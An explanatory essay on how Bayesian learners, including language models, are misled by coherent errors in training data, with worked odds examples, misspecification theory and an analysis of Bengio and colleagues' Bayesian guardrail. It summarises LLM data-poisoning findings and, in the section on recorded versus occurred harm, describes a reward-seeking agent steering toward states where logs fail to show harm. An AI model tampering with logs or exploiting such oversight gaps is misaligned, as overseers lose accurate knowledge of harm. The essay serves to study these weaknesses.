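# Bayesian learners and systematically biased training data

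## What a Bayesian learner does with evidence, and how a corpus can mislead it

A Bayesian learner, which may be a person, a computer program or a mathematical idealisation, starts with a probability for each of several competing theories. As evidence comes in, it works out how well each theory predicted that evidence and moves probability toward the better predictors. When the evidence is sound, more of it generally brings the learner closer to the truth.

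Many learners today get their evidence from text. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from a corpus, a very large collection of documents gathered mostly from the web. Many of these documents contain mistakes, but scattered mistakes do little lasting harm because they tend to cancel out. Mistakes do more harm when many documents are wrong in the same direction, because a government promoted a story, an attacker planted one, or writers kept copying an old error. A learner that treats such documents as ordinary evidence can reject the true theory and become more confident in a false one as the corpus grows. This old statistical problem has some practical importance now that some researchers propose building safer AI systems around approximate Bayesian inference.

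### Bayes' rule in odds form

A *record* is one item of training data, such as a document, a laboratory report or a logged measurement. It is distinct from the fact it is about: a report that a compound is toxic exists whether or not the compound is toxic. A *theory* is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible set of records. The *prior* is the probability a learner gives a theory before seeing any records, and the *likelihood* is the probability the theory gives to the records that actually turned up. The *posterior* is the theory's probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the other two multiplied together:

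posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

To turn this into an actual probability, the learner has to divide by the sum of prior times likelihood over every theory under consideration. With only two theories there is a shortcut. Write the rule once for each theory, divide one line by the other, and the awkward sum cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a ratio of two probabilities, so if a theory has probability 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, the theory's odds are 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the records under one theory divided by their probability under the other. A record that was four times as probable under one theory as under the other multiplies that theory's odds by four, whatever they were before.

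Logarithms simplify the arithmetic further because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so even odds are 0 bits, odds of 4 to 1 are 2 bits, and odds of about 1,000 to 1 are 10 bits. Each record then raises or lowers a running total by a fixed amount.

### Thirty honest reports

Suppose a chemical compound is harmless, and a learner has to find this out from laboratory reports. The learner considers two theories, "harmless" and "toxic", and starts with even odds. Each honest report is right with probability 0.8, whichever theory is true. Thirty reports arrive, of which 24 say "harmless" and 6 say "toxic", the expected split at that error rate.

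A verdict of "harmless" has probability 0.8 if the compound is harmless and 0.2 if it is toxic, so it multiplies the odds for "harmless" by 4. A verdict of "toxic" divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, 24 correct reports and 6 mistaken ones give odds of 4²⁴ ÷ 4⁶ = 4¹⁸, or about 7×10¹⁰ to 1, that the compound is harmless. In bits, the correct reports contribute 48 and the mistaken ones subtract 12, leaving 36.

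The prior hardly matters here. A learner that began with odds of a million to one against "harmless" would still end up at nearly 69,000 to 1 in its favour. Only the surplus of 18 reports affects the odds, so 1,018 verdicts of "harmless" against 1,000 of "toxic" would yield the same result. A human reader would suspect from that near tie that the laboratories are much less reliable than advertised, but a learner that holds the figure of 0.8 fixed cannot. Adding twenty planted reports of "toxic" to the honest thirty would be enough to make its odds favour the false theory.

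### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 4¹⁸ depends on three assumptions. The first is that the reports are independent given the truth about the compound, so a mistake in one report does not make a mistake in another more likely. If one laboratory copies another's verdict, the two reports together should count for a factor of only 4, and a learner that multiplies by 16 has counted the same test twice.

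The learner also needs the correct error rate. If it assumed that each report is right with probability 0.6, each verdict would change the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4, and the same thirty reports would give odds of only about 1,500 to 1. At 0.5 the reports would provide no information, and below 0.5 a verdict of "harmless" would count as evidence of toxicity.

The last assumption is that nobody chose the reports in order to mislead. It is easy to overlook because a selected report can be genuine. If the learner sees only the six mistaken reports from the thirty, its odds become 4⁶, about 4,100 to 1, for "toxic", even though all six came from honest laboratories. The learner applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it used the probability that six laboratories would reach this verdict when it needed the probability that someone would show it these six reports.

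Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied this kind of selection in a computer simulation. Their scientists compare action A, which succeeds half the time, with action B, which is slightly better. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no tests of their own, and update by Bayes' rule on the results that reach them. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and forwards only those that favour A. Under many settings, the scientists came to believe that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that A was, even though nobody had fabricated or suppressed any findings. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. Some of the effect comes from double counting, because the same result can reach a policy maker from both a scientist and the propagandist, so the simulation also departs from the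 assumption that pieces of evidence are independent.

The model is based on a historical case. Weatherall and colleagues recount that in 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research that suited the industry.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to build on Bayesian inference, assumes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that the training data are genuine and "not consistently erroneous". He warns that the posterior could otherwise point to completely wrong conclusions. The learner cannot check this assumption by applying Bayes' rule more carefully, because the assumption is about the world outside the learner.

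### What "approximately Bayesian" means for a neural network

The calculation is easy with two theories, but nobody can do it exactly with every theory that might explain a corpus. A user usually wants an answer to a question, and Bengio's *AI Scientists* describes how Bayesian inference supplies one by averaging the theories' answers, each weighted by its theory's posterior probability. In the compound example, a learner that considers the two theories equally likely gives probability 0.5 to the next honest report being "harmless". After the thirty reports, the theory "harmless" has almost all the weight, and the average moves to 0.8.

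A neural network can approximate this posterior average without listing any theories. During training it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its penalty is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came. In bits, the loss is about 0.3 for a probability of 0.8 and about 6.6 for a probability of 0.01, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved that this penalty pushes a network toward Bayesian answers. In their setup, a program generates training data by drawing a task from a prior and then drawing examples from that task. The expected log loss is then the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains even for the exact posterior average, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between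 the network's prediction and the posterior average, which is zero only when the two agree. Training can therefore reduce the expected loss only by moving the network's predictions toward the posterior average.

Trained networks can come close to exact Bayesian inference. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated coin flips in which each coin had its own bias. They showed it 32 flips, 5 of them ones. Exact Bayesian inference puts the probability of a one on the next flip at 6/34, or about 0.18. To recover the network's implicit posterior over the bias, they had it continue the sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed run. The distribution of those shares closely matched the exact posterior. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match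 on a harder estimation problem.

Trained networks do not always match an exact Bayesian predictor. When the training tasks come from a fixed list, an exact Bayesian predictor considers only the tasks on that list. Aswadi and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that, once the list is long enough, transformers predict as though tasks outside it could also occur. On sequences longer than those in training, the network in *Universal priors* behaved as if it had raised the likelihood to some power before applying Bayes' rule, which gives each observation more or less weight than in exact Bayesian updating.

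"Approximately Bayesian" therefore means that training pushes the network's predictions toward a posterior average, and that they roughly match it. These results come from artificial data with a known prior. Web text has no known prior, so separate experiments are needed to test how closely ordinary language models follow Bayes' rule. Log loss measures how well a network predicts records, so where most records on a topic repeat a falsehood, the network lowers its loss by predicting the falsehood.

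This leaves two gaps, one between the network and the posterior and another between the posterior and the truth. Bengio argues that larger networks trained for longer converge on the Bayesian answer, but this addresses only the first gap. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede the second in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), writing that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". Misspecification means that no theory the learner considers correctly describes how its records came about. More computing power does not help with that, because if systematically false records have pulled the posterior away from the truth, a better approximation of the posterior reproduces the mistake more accurately.

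### Four kinds of bad data

The mildest kind is random noise. A tired annotator labelling animal photographs marks a cat as a dog, and later a dog as a cat. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, faulty annotation and sensor failure among the everyday sources of wrong labels. The six mistaken reports on the compound are noise in this sense.

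An inherited error is a single mistake that many documents share. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, counted 22 papers containing the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They trace it to the scanning of two articles from the 1950s, when software joined a word in one column to words in the next. They think a mistranslation from Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, later brought the phrase into new papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reported a different conjecture by the software engineer Alexander Magazinov, that an AI model picked up the scanning error and fraudulent authors copied its output. On either account, the papers are not 22 separate observations. When Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original articles to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase,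 while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o.

In a coordinated campaign, an organisation produces or steers many documents so that they support one account. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) compared CulturaX, a public training corpus, with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates, and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share can be much higher in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. These figures measure where text came from, not whether it is false. Much state media output is presumably accurate, and some of its slant will come from what editors leave out, as with the tobacco pamphlet.

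Targeted poisoning means deliberately placing records in training data to change what a model learns. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reports that in a simulated attack on medical topics, researchers found that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents however large the corpus is, so the proportion of poisoned data may be the wrong measure.

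Inherited errors, campaigns and poisoning have different causes, and only poisoning requires someone who intends to manipulate a model. All three produce *coherent error*, a set of false records that follow one consistent rule or story. Coherent error is different in kind from random noise, where more data can help a learner identify the correct theory. Suppose chance flips 20% of the labels in a collection. The correct theory then disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a theory that is wrong about one case in ten disagrees with 26%, because it matches only the flipped labels on the cases it gets wrong. The correct theory still fits better, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect. This is why many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy under random noise, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes, provided the noise rate stays clearly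 below one half.

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples an adversary may corrupt, but the adversary can replace each of them with anything. A theorem of Kearns and Li, presented by Diochnos, implies that a learner cannot guarantee an error rate below 10% when the malicious noise rate is one in eleven (about 9%), however many examples it sees. The adversary can choose the corrupted examples so that the data look the same whichever of two hypotheses is true, so more data does not help the learner tell them apart.

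Diochnos also shows that if the adversary can alter only the labels, at randomly chosen points and at a rate below one half, learning needs no more examples than it does under random noise. The damage comes from the adversary's ability to choose the examples as well as their labels, and so to concentrate false records on one topic. Coherent errors in a real corpus cluster in much the same way. State-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues examined, but as much as 24% of those about political leaders and institutions.

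## Eliminating theories by likelihood, and how false records break the guarantee

Together, the thirty honest reports nearly ruled out the theory that the compound is toxic, although no single report refuted it. In this process, called *elimination by likelihood*, theories that predict the records badly lose nearly all their posterior probability.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the process into a safety guarantee. They consider an AI agent whose proposed actions must pass a *guardrail*, a check that blocks any action too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true, which nobody knows, so they look for an upper bound on it that a learner can compute from its posterior.

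Their example is a committee whose members each hold a different theory. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member foresees. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the risk, although it may forbid a great deal. In practice some theories fit the data much better than others, so the committee can ignore members whose theories have become implausible. This requires a proof that it will not ignore the correct member.

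### From the posterior to a bound on harm

In the simplest case, the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The learner has a list of distinct theories, which may be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. One of these theories, the true one, generated the records, and the learner gave it a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, so after some finite number of records it becomes the most probable theory and stays so. They derive this from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949.

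Each record can shift the log odds between the true theory and a rival by a different amount, but the average shift toward the true theory is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is positive whenever the two theories differ. In the compound example, a report adds 2 bits with probability 0.8 and subtracts 2 bits with probability 0.2. The average gain is therefore 1.2 bits per report, which gives the 36 bits from thirty reports.

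This result can be used to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm. Each theory gives a probability of harm, and the cautious theory is the one for which that probability multiplied by the theory's posterior is largest. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have the largest product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does. The cautious theory's estimate of harm is therefore at least as high as the true probability, so if the estimate is acceptably low, the action is acceptably safe. The proof shows that this holds after enough records, but does not give the number needed.

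### When the records depend on one another

An agent's records are rarely independent, because what it observes depends on what it did earlier. The true theory may then never gain a higher likelihood than its rivals. For example, two theories can make identical predictions from some point on, and no later record will distinguish them.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any small number δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however many records arrive. If the prior is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, this floor is 0.005. They also construct a case in which the posterior falls almost to the floor with probability δ, so no higher floor holds in general.

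The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which does not rise on average as long as the true theory generates the records. It behaves like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, sell it if it rose that far, and make money on average, which contradicts the assumption.

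The compound example shows the averaging at work. If the compound is harmless, a report of "harmless" arrives with probability 0.8 and divides the odds on "toxic" by 4. A report of "toxic" arrives with probability 0.2 and multiplies them by 4. The average factor is

0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1

so the odds on the false theory fluctuate but do not grow on average.

The learner uses the floor to decide which theories to keep. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.1 and four theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. The learner keeps the top two and drops the third, because 0.07 is less than a tenth of 0.97, and it drops the fourth for the same reason, because 0.03 is less than a tenth of 1. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of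 the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory belongs to this plausible set at every step. When it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from any theory in the set. The guardrail blocks an action when that highest estimate exceeds a threshold C.

Whoever chooses α doesn't know which theory is true, so they must assume that the true theory's prior wasn't too low. The threshold idea carried over into Scientist AI, a later proposal for a predictor without goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log odds of harm by a set amount.

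### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. There were ten arms, and the agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each. A hidden list determined which features paid. An arm's average payoff was the number of paying features it had, and random noise was added to every payoff. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule after each payoff.

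The agent favoured arms with high expected payoffs, but if a payoff exceeded a certain threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers averaged their results over 10,000 episodes.

The results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the plausible set shrank toward the single most probable theory, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the set held so many theories that at least one usually predicted an explosion, so the guardrail blocked almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates of harm by posterior weight, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

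The theorem guarantees nothing in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, the prior of each list. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of one half, a large α usually produced an underestimate. Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the hidden list itself, many agents still died at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

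The theorems' premise held throughout the experiment. Every payoff came from the hidden list by the rule the agent assumed, and nobody altered a payoff before the agent saw it. The game therefore measures how much payoff the agent loses by being cautious when the records are accurate. It did not test how the guardrail behaves when records are false.

### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

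All these results assume that the true theory is on the learner's list and generated the records. The second condition matters most. Bengio and colleagues write that "because the true theory generated the data, its posterior tends to increase". In their sense, the true theory is the one that correctly describes the process that produced the records, including any errors introduced between an event and its log entry, but we usually want the learner to find the theory that is right about the events themselves.

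In an example from their paper, the learner has a variable for harm and two theories about what it means. On the first theory, the variable is 1 when harm has occurred. On the second, it is 1 when the log records harm. The theories agree about everything else. While the recording process works, they assign the same probability to every record, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives. When the recording process fails, the next record comes from the log, and the second theory predicts it better. The odds then move toward that theory on average, perhaps dramatically.

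Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose a sensor is stuck at "no harm". After an explosion, the "occurred" theory gives probability 0.99 to an entry of "harm", while the "recorded" theory accounts for the stuck sensor and gives that entry probability 0.01. The log shows "no harm", so the odds shift toward the "recorded" theory by a factor of 99. After a second explosion, the total shift is a factor of nearly 10,000. The designers wanted the guardrail to use the "occurred" theory because it is the one about harm, but the "recorded" theory is the true one in the theorem's sense, so Bayes' rule worked correctly.

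An agent that seeks reward could exploit this by steering toward states in which the log fails to show harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial defence. Both theories fit the records equally well until the log first fails to show harm, so with a small enough α the plausible set very probably contains both. If the "occurred" theory also counts tampering with the log as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This defence requires the log to have been accurate until then, so it doesn't apply to a corpus of web text that already contains planted and inherited errors.

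### Twenty planted reports

The harmless compound from the earlier example has thirty honest reports, 24 of "harmless" and 6 of "toxic". Someone who wants the compound off the market plants twenty more reports of "toxic". The learner cannot tell the planted reports from the honest ones and assumes that each of the fifty is right with probability 0.8.

The tally is 24 reports against toxicity and 26 for it. Each surplus report multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds are 4² = 16 to 1 that the compound is toxic, a probability of 94%. The honest reports had supplied 36 bits of evidence for the truth, and each planted report removed 2.

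Odds of sixteen to one are a mild error, which further honest data would correct. But if the corpus grows tenfold in the same proportions, to 300 honest reports and 200 planted ones, the tally becomes 260 reports for "toxic" and 240 against. The surplus of 20 reports gives odds of 4²⁰, or about 10¹² to 1, for the false theory, so the learner is now nearly certain of it. Each report adds an average of 0.08 bits to the case for "toxic", and nothing in the procedure stops the total from growing.

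The *contamination rate*, the fraction of records that do not come from the process the learner assumes, is 40% here. No method could settle the question from these reports alone at that rate, so the learner's confidence is a greater fault than its failure to find the answer. The split in the reports is itself evidence that something is wrong. The learner should expect about 400 of the 500 reports to be "harmless" if that theory is true and about 100 if "toxic" is true, with a standard deviation of 9 in each case. The actual count of 240 is more than 15 standard deviations from both. Bayes' rule compares the theories only with each other, so a theory can win even if it predicts the records terribly, as long as its rivals do worse.

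The floor on the truth's posterior fails for the same reason. Its proof needs the odds on the false theory to stay level on average. With planted reports in the mix, 48% of reports say "harmless" and 52% say "toxic", so the average factor is

0.48 × ¼ + 0.52 × 4 = 2.2

and the odds on the falsehood more than double on average with each report.

The consequences for a guardrail are worst when the compound is toxic and the planted reports describe it as harmless. Suppose the proportions are the same as before. With even priors and δ at 0.01, the theorem gives an α just below 0.005. After fifty reports the true theory still has a posterior of 1/17, or about 6%, and the guardrail keeps it. After a hundred reports the odds against it are 256 to 1, so its posterior is below 0.004 and it drops out of the plausible set. The guardrail then estimates harm only from the theory that the compound is harmless.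 According to the theorem, the true theory should drop out in at most 1% of cases. With records in these proportions it drops out every time, because the theory that correctly identifies the compound as toxic is wrong about how the reports were produced, so the reports were not generated by it.

### Where the posterior goes when every theory is wrong

Statisticians have studied this situation since at least the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of theories even when none of them is correct. The set consists of the theories closest to the process that produced the records, where closeness means low *relative entropy*, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a process P and a theory T it is

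D(P‖T) = Σ P(record) × log₂ [P(record) ÷ T(record)]

with the sum running over every possible record. It measures how many bits per record a learner loses, on average, by predicting with T when the records come from P.

In the planted example, P produces "harmless" 48% of the time. The theory "harmless" predicts 80% and has a relative entropy of 0.36 bits from P, while the theory "toxic" predicts 20% and has a relative entropy of 0.28 bits. The false theory, "toxic", is closer to P and so gains 0.08 bits per report on the true one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the simplest form of this result, for a finite list of theories like this one. The posterior concentrates on the closest theory if one theory is strictly closest, every relative entropy is finite and every prior is above zero.

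Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very large families of theories. The extension mainly requires that the prior give enough probability to the neighbourhood of the closest theory and that the family not be too complex. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped the requirement that records be independent. Under his conditions, a worse theory loses posterior probability exponentially, at a rate equal to its relative entropy per record minus that of the best theory. Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result adapts in the same way, with the closest theories replacing the true one. The learner still converges, but the safety claim is weaker because the closest theory may predict less harm than the action would really cause.

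The posterior may never settle if two theories are equally close. Berk gave one example, and Bengio and colleagues give another. In theirs, a fair coin produces the records, and the learner considers only two possible biases, equally far from fair in opposite directions. The log odds between them follow a random walk, so the learner keeps switching forever between near certainty in one bias and near certainty in the other. The same happens in the compound example at a contamination rate of 37.5%, where the planted reports exactly offset the honest majority.

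A bad prior matters less as records accumulate. More data generally does not fix misspecification, however, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. It can even make matters worse, because the learner's stated uncertainty shrinks around the wrong answer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured this effect in a non-Bayesian method that also relies on a fitted model. The method computes a floor that should, in 95% of cases, lie below a system's true probability of complete success. When the model was correct, the floor did so in 94 to 96% of cases at every sample size. When the model was wrong, it did so in 36% of cases with 250 observations and in 1% with 2,000. The wrong model matched the correct one on the summary statistics that the method used, so no check on those statistics could have revealed the error.

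Economists call the value that a misspecified model converges to *pseudo-true*, and they disagree about what it is useful for. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, asked when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong should believe the pseudo-true value anyway. In the class of problems they study, this requires a prior under which the misspecification is negligible, and seemingly small changes to that prior destroy the result. They note that without some limit on how wrong the model may be, nothing can be learned from the data about the quantity of interest. Data can show that a model is wrong by at least a certain amount, as the 24–26 split does, but not that it is wrong by no more than that. The learner in the compound example has in effect adopted a prior under which misspecification is negligible, since it gives no probability to planted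 reports.

### When the closest theory loses as well

Convergence on the closest theory still requires conditions beyond a reasonable prior. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) illustrates this with examples. When those conditions fail, a Bayesian learner can permanently do worse than the best theory on its list.

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed such a case. The learner has an infinite list of rules for predicting a yes-or-no label. One good rule errs on 20% of cases, while every other rule errs on, say, 30%. The bad rules are always correct on easy cases and no better than a coin toss on hard ones. Because the list is infinite, some bad rule will have been correct on every hard case so far by luck. Its prior is low because it is far down the list,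 but its perfect record can outweigh that. In this example, the penalty is about 0.60 bits per case for a lucky rule's low prior and about 0.72 for the good rule's errors. As more cases arrive, the lucky rule begins to fail, and another from further down the list replaces it.

The learner's error rate therefore stays near 30% however much data it gets. In the worst version that Grünwald and Langford prove, the best rule errs on 20% of cases and the learner on nearly 36%. This can happen whatever prior the good rule starts with, short of certainty. A simple method that weighs each rule's observed error rate against its complexity does find the good rule from the same data. The Bayesian learner fails because it assumes that the good rule's errors can't be predicted from the features of a case, when here they partly can.

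This does not contradict the convergence theorems, which typically assume either that the family of theories is simple or that it contains every mixture of its theories. Grünwald and Langford's family meets neither condition. They concede that their way of turning rules into probability distributions is not always the one Bayesians use in practice, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

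Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, gave a more ordinary example, a simulation of fitting curves to data. The correct answer was a flat line. About half the points were scattered around it with random noise, and the other half lay exactly on it, at a single spot. The learner assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was available to the learner and had substantial prior probability, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which hurt its predictions. A learner given only one large but finite family of curves eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would have.

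Grünwald and van Ommen say that their findings contradict the "folk wisdom" that Bayes tends to find the closest theory, though they add that someone still needs to check how far real data behave this way. Their simulation contained no false records. Half of the records were unusually accurate, and this misled the learner because its assumption about noise did not allow for it. If all goes well, then, a learner trained on a corpus with planted records converges on the theory closest to the corrupted process, but it may not do even that when it has an enormous number of theories to consider.

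### Theories that forbid an error

The planted reports had to be numerous to succeed because both theories about the compound allowed for mistakes. A theory that allows for no mistakes is much easier to eliminate. Jewson notes that log loss grows without limit as the probability that a theory gave to the record approaches zero. If that probability is exactly zero, the theory's prior is multiplied by zero, so its posterior is zero however well it predicted earlier records. Later evidence cannot raise it again.

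Suppose the laboratories are infallible, and add to the learner's list the theory that the compound is harmless and no report is ever wrong. After thirty reports of "harmless", this theory leads the theory "harmless, with reports right 80% of the time" by a factor of about 800. One planted report of "toxic" then reduces its posterior to zero, although it was right about both the compound and the laboratories. The 80% theory now leads, and in this case it happens to be right about the compound too.

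The learner does worse if every theory that allows for the false record is wrong about the facts. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) considers a learner with only two theories of a coin, that it never lands heads and that it lands heads half the time. If the coin actually has tails on both sides and a clerk mistypes one flip in a thousand, then after a thousand flips and one typing error the learner is certain that the coin is fair, even though a fair coin would produce so few heads with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁹⁸. The fair-coin theory is also the closer of the two in relative entropy, since the theory of no heads is infinitely far from any process that ever records one. The paper concludes that the theory closest in relative entropy can be a poor target.

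If a theory gives a false record a probability slightly above zero, the record does not eliminate the theory but can still count heavily against it. A theory that gives a record probability 0.001 loses about 10 bits to a rival that gives it probability 1, as much as the theory "harmless" loses from five planted reports in the running example. An attacker therefore needs the fewest false records against theories that make the firmest predictions, as well-tested scientific theories often do. For example, a law of physics rules out perpetual motion, so a learner that treats a document describing a working perpetual-motion machine as a measurement will reject the law and conclude that the machine works.

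Bengio counts on this kind of elimination to clear away conspiracy theories and incoherent text, because he expects a theory inconsistent with the data to have a vanishing likelihood. He considers a missing true theory the most important error for safety, since it can make an AI confidently wrong about harm, whereas an extra false theory in the posterior may only make it too cautious. He is concerned with theories that a neural network has failed to find, and he proposes wider searches to recover them. But a false record that a true theory rules out removes that theory from the exact posterior, so a wider search can't recover it.

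## Correlated errors: how much many agreeing documents are worth

In the fifty-report example, the twenty planted reports outweighed the honest majority because the learner treated each one as a separate test of the compound. Given the information that all twenty came from one author, it could have counted them as one report. The tally would then have been 24 reports of "harmless" against 7 of "toxic", giving odds of 4¹⁷ to 1, or about 17 billion to 1, that the compound is harmless.

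Documents that agree are often only partly independent. Two laboratories may buy reagents from the same supplier, and two encyclopedias may rely on the same textbook. Their errors are then *correlated*, meaning that a mistake in one makes the same mistake in the other more likely.

### The effective number of independent reports

Suppose there are n reports, each report's error has variance v, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when reports always err together. The smaller the variance of the average error, the more a learner can rely on the average of the reports.

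To find it, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance contains n terms of v, one for each report, and n(n − 1) terms of ρv, one for each report paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

For m independent reports the variance would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

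m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call m the *effective sample size* and often credit the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are worth 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9, independent reports. A thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of reports is worth more than 1/ρ, or 10. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, roughly halves the value of a hundred reports.

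Averaging therefore stops helping at some point. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes this point about voters who are each right with probability p and whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ. As the number of voters grows, the variance of the share who are right approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero.

The thirty honest reports on the compound supplied 36 bits of evidence. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only 7.7 independent reports. Reducing the evidence in proportion leaves about 9 bits, or odds of 600 to 1 instead of 70 billion to 1. This reduction is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors but only a rough approximation for yes-or-no reports.

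### One mistake or twenty

Suppose twenty documents all make the same false claim, and each had a 1% chance of making it. If their errors are independent, the probability that all twenty make the claim is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If all twenty copied a single source with the same 1% chance of error, the probability is 0.01, because only one mistake had to happen. The agreement is therefore 10³⁸ times more probable given a shared source than given independent errors.

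A learner that considers only independent errors assigns a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, to all twenty documents being right, and 10⁻⁴⁰ to all twenty being wrong. If the documents make the same false claim because their errors are correlated, the learner still multiplies the odds in favour of that claim by nearly 10⁴⁰.

Now suppose the learner assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the documents sharing a source. If the claim is false, the probability of the twenty records is about 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, and the factor in favour of the claim falls to about 82,000. That is still strong evidence, but a good prior against the claim or a few direct measurements could now outweigh it.

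Adding more documents does not restore the lost certainty. With these numbers, the factor peaks at about 96,000 after four documents, then falls to about 100 after a thousand agreeing documents. A thousand independent documents would contain about ten mistakes, so perfect agreement suggests a shared source, and one source that errs 1% of the time multiplies the odds by only 99. The learner therefore needs to judge which documents share a source, which some algorithms try to infer from the mistakes sources have in common.

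The effective sample size is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose that each of twenty documents is wrong 1% of the time, and that all twenty copy a single source on one topic in ten but err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two documents' errors is then exactly 0.1, and the twenty are worth about 7 independent ones. Seven independent documents would all be wrong once in 10¹⁴ cases. The twenty are all wrong about once in a thousand, because they copy the same source on a tenth of topics and that source is wrong 1% of the time. The formula describes the average error, which can be small even when unanimous errors are fairly common.

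### Inherited errors in science

When a laboratory measures a physical constant, it publishes a value with an error bar. Youden explained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that the error bar often comes from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Repeated observations reveal random scatter, but a miscalibrated instrument shifts them all in the same direction. Henrion and Fischhoff examined historical measurements in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2012) and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Later values repeatedly fell outside the error bars.

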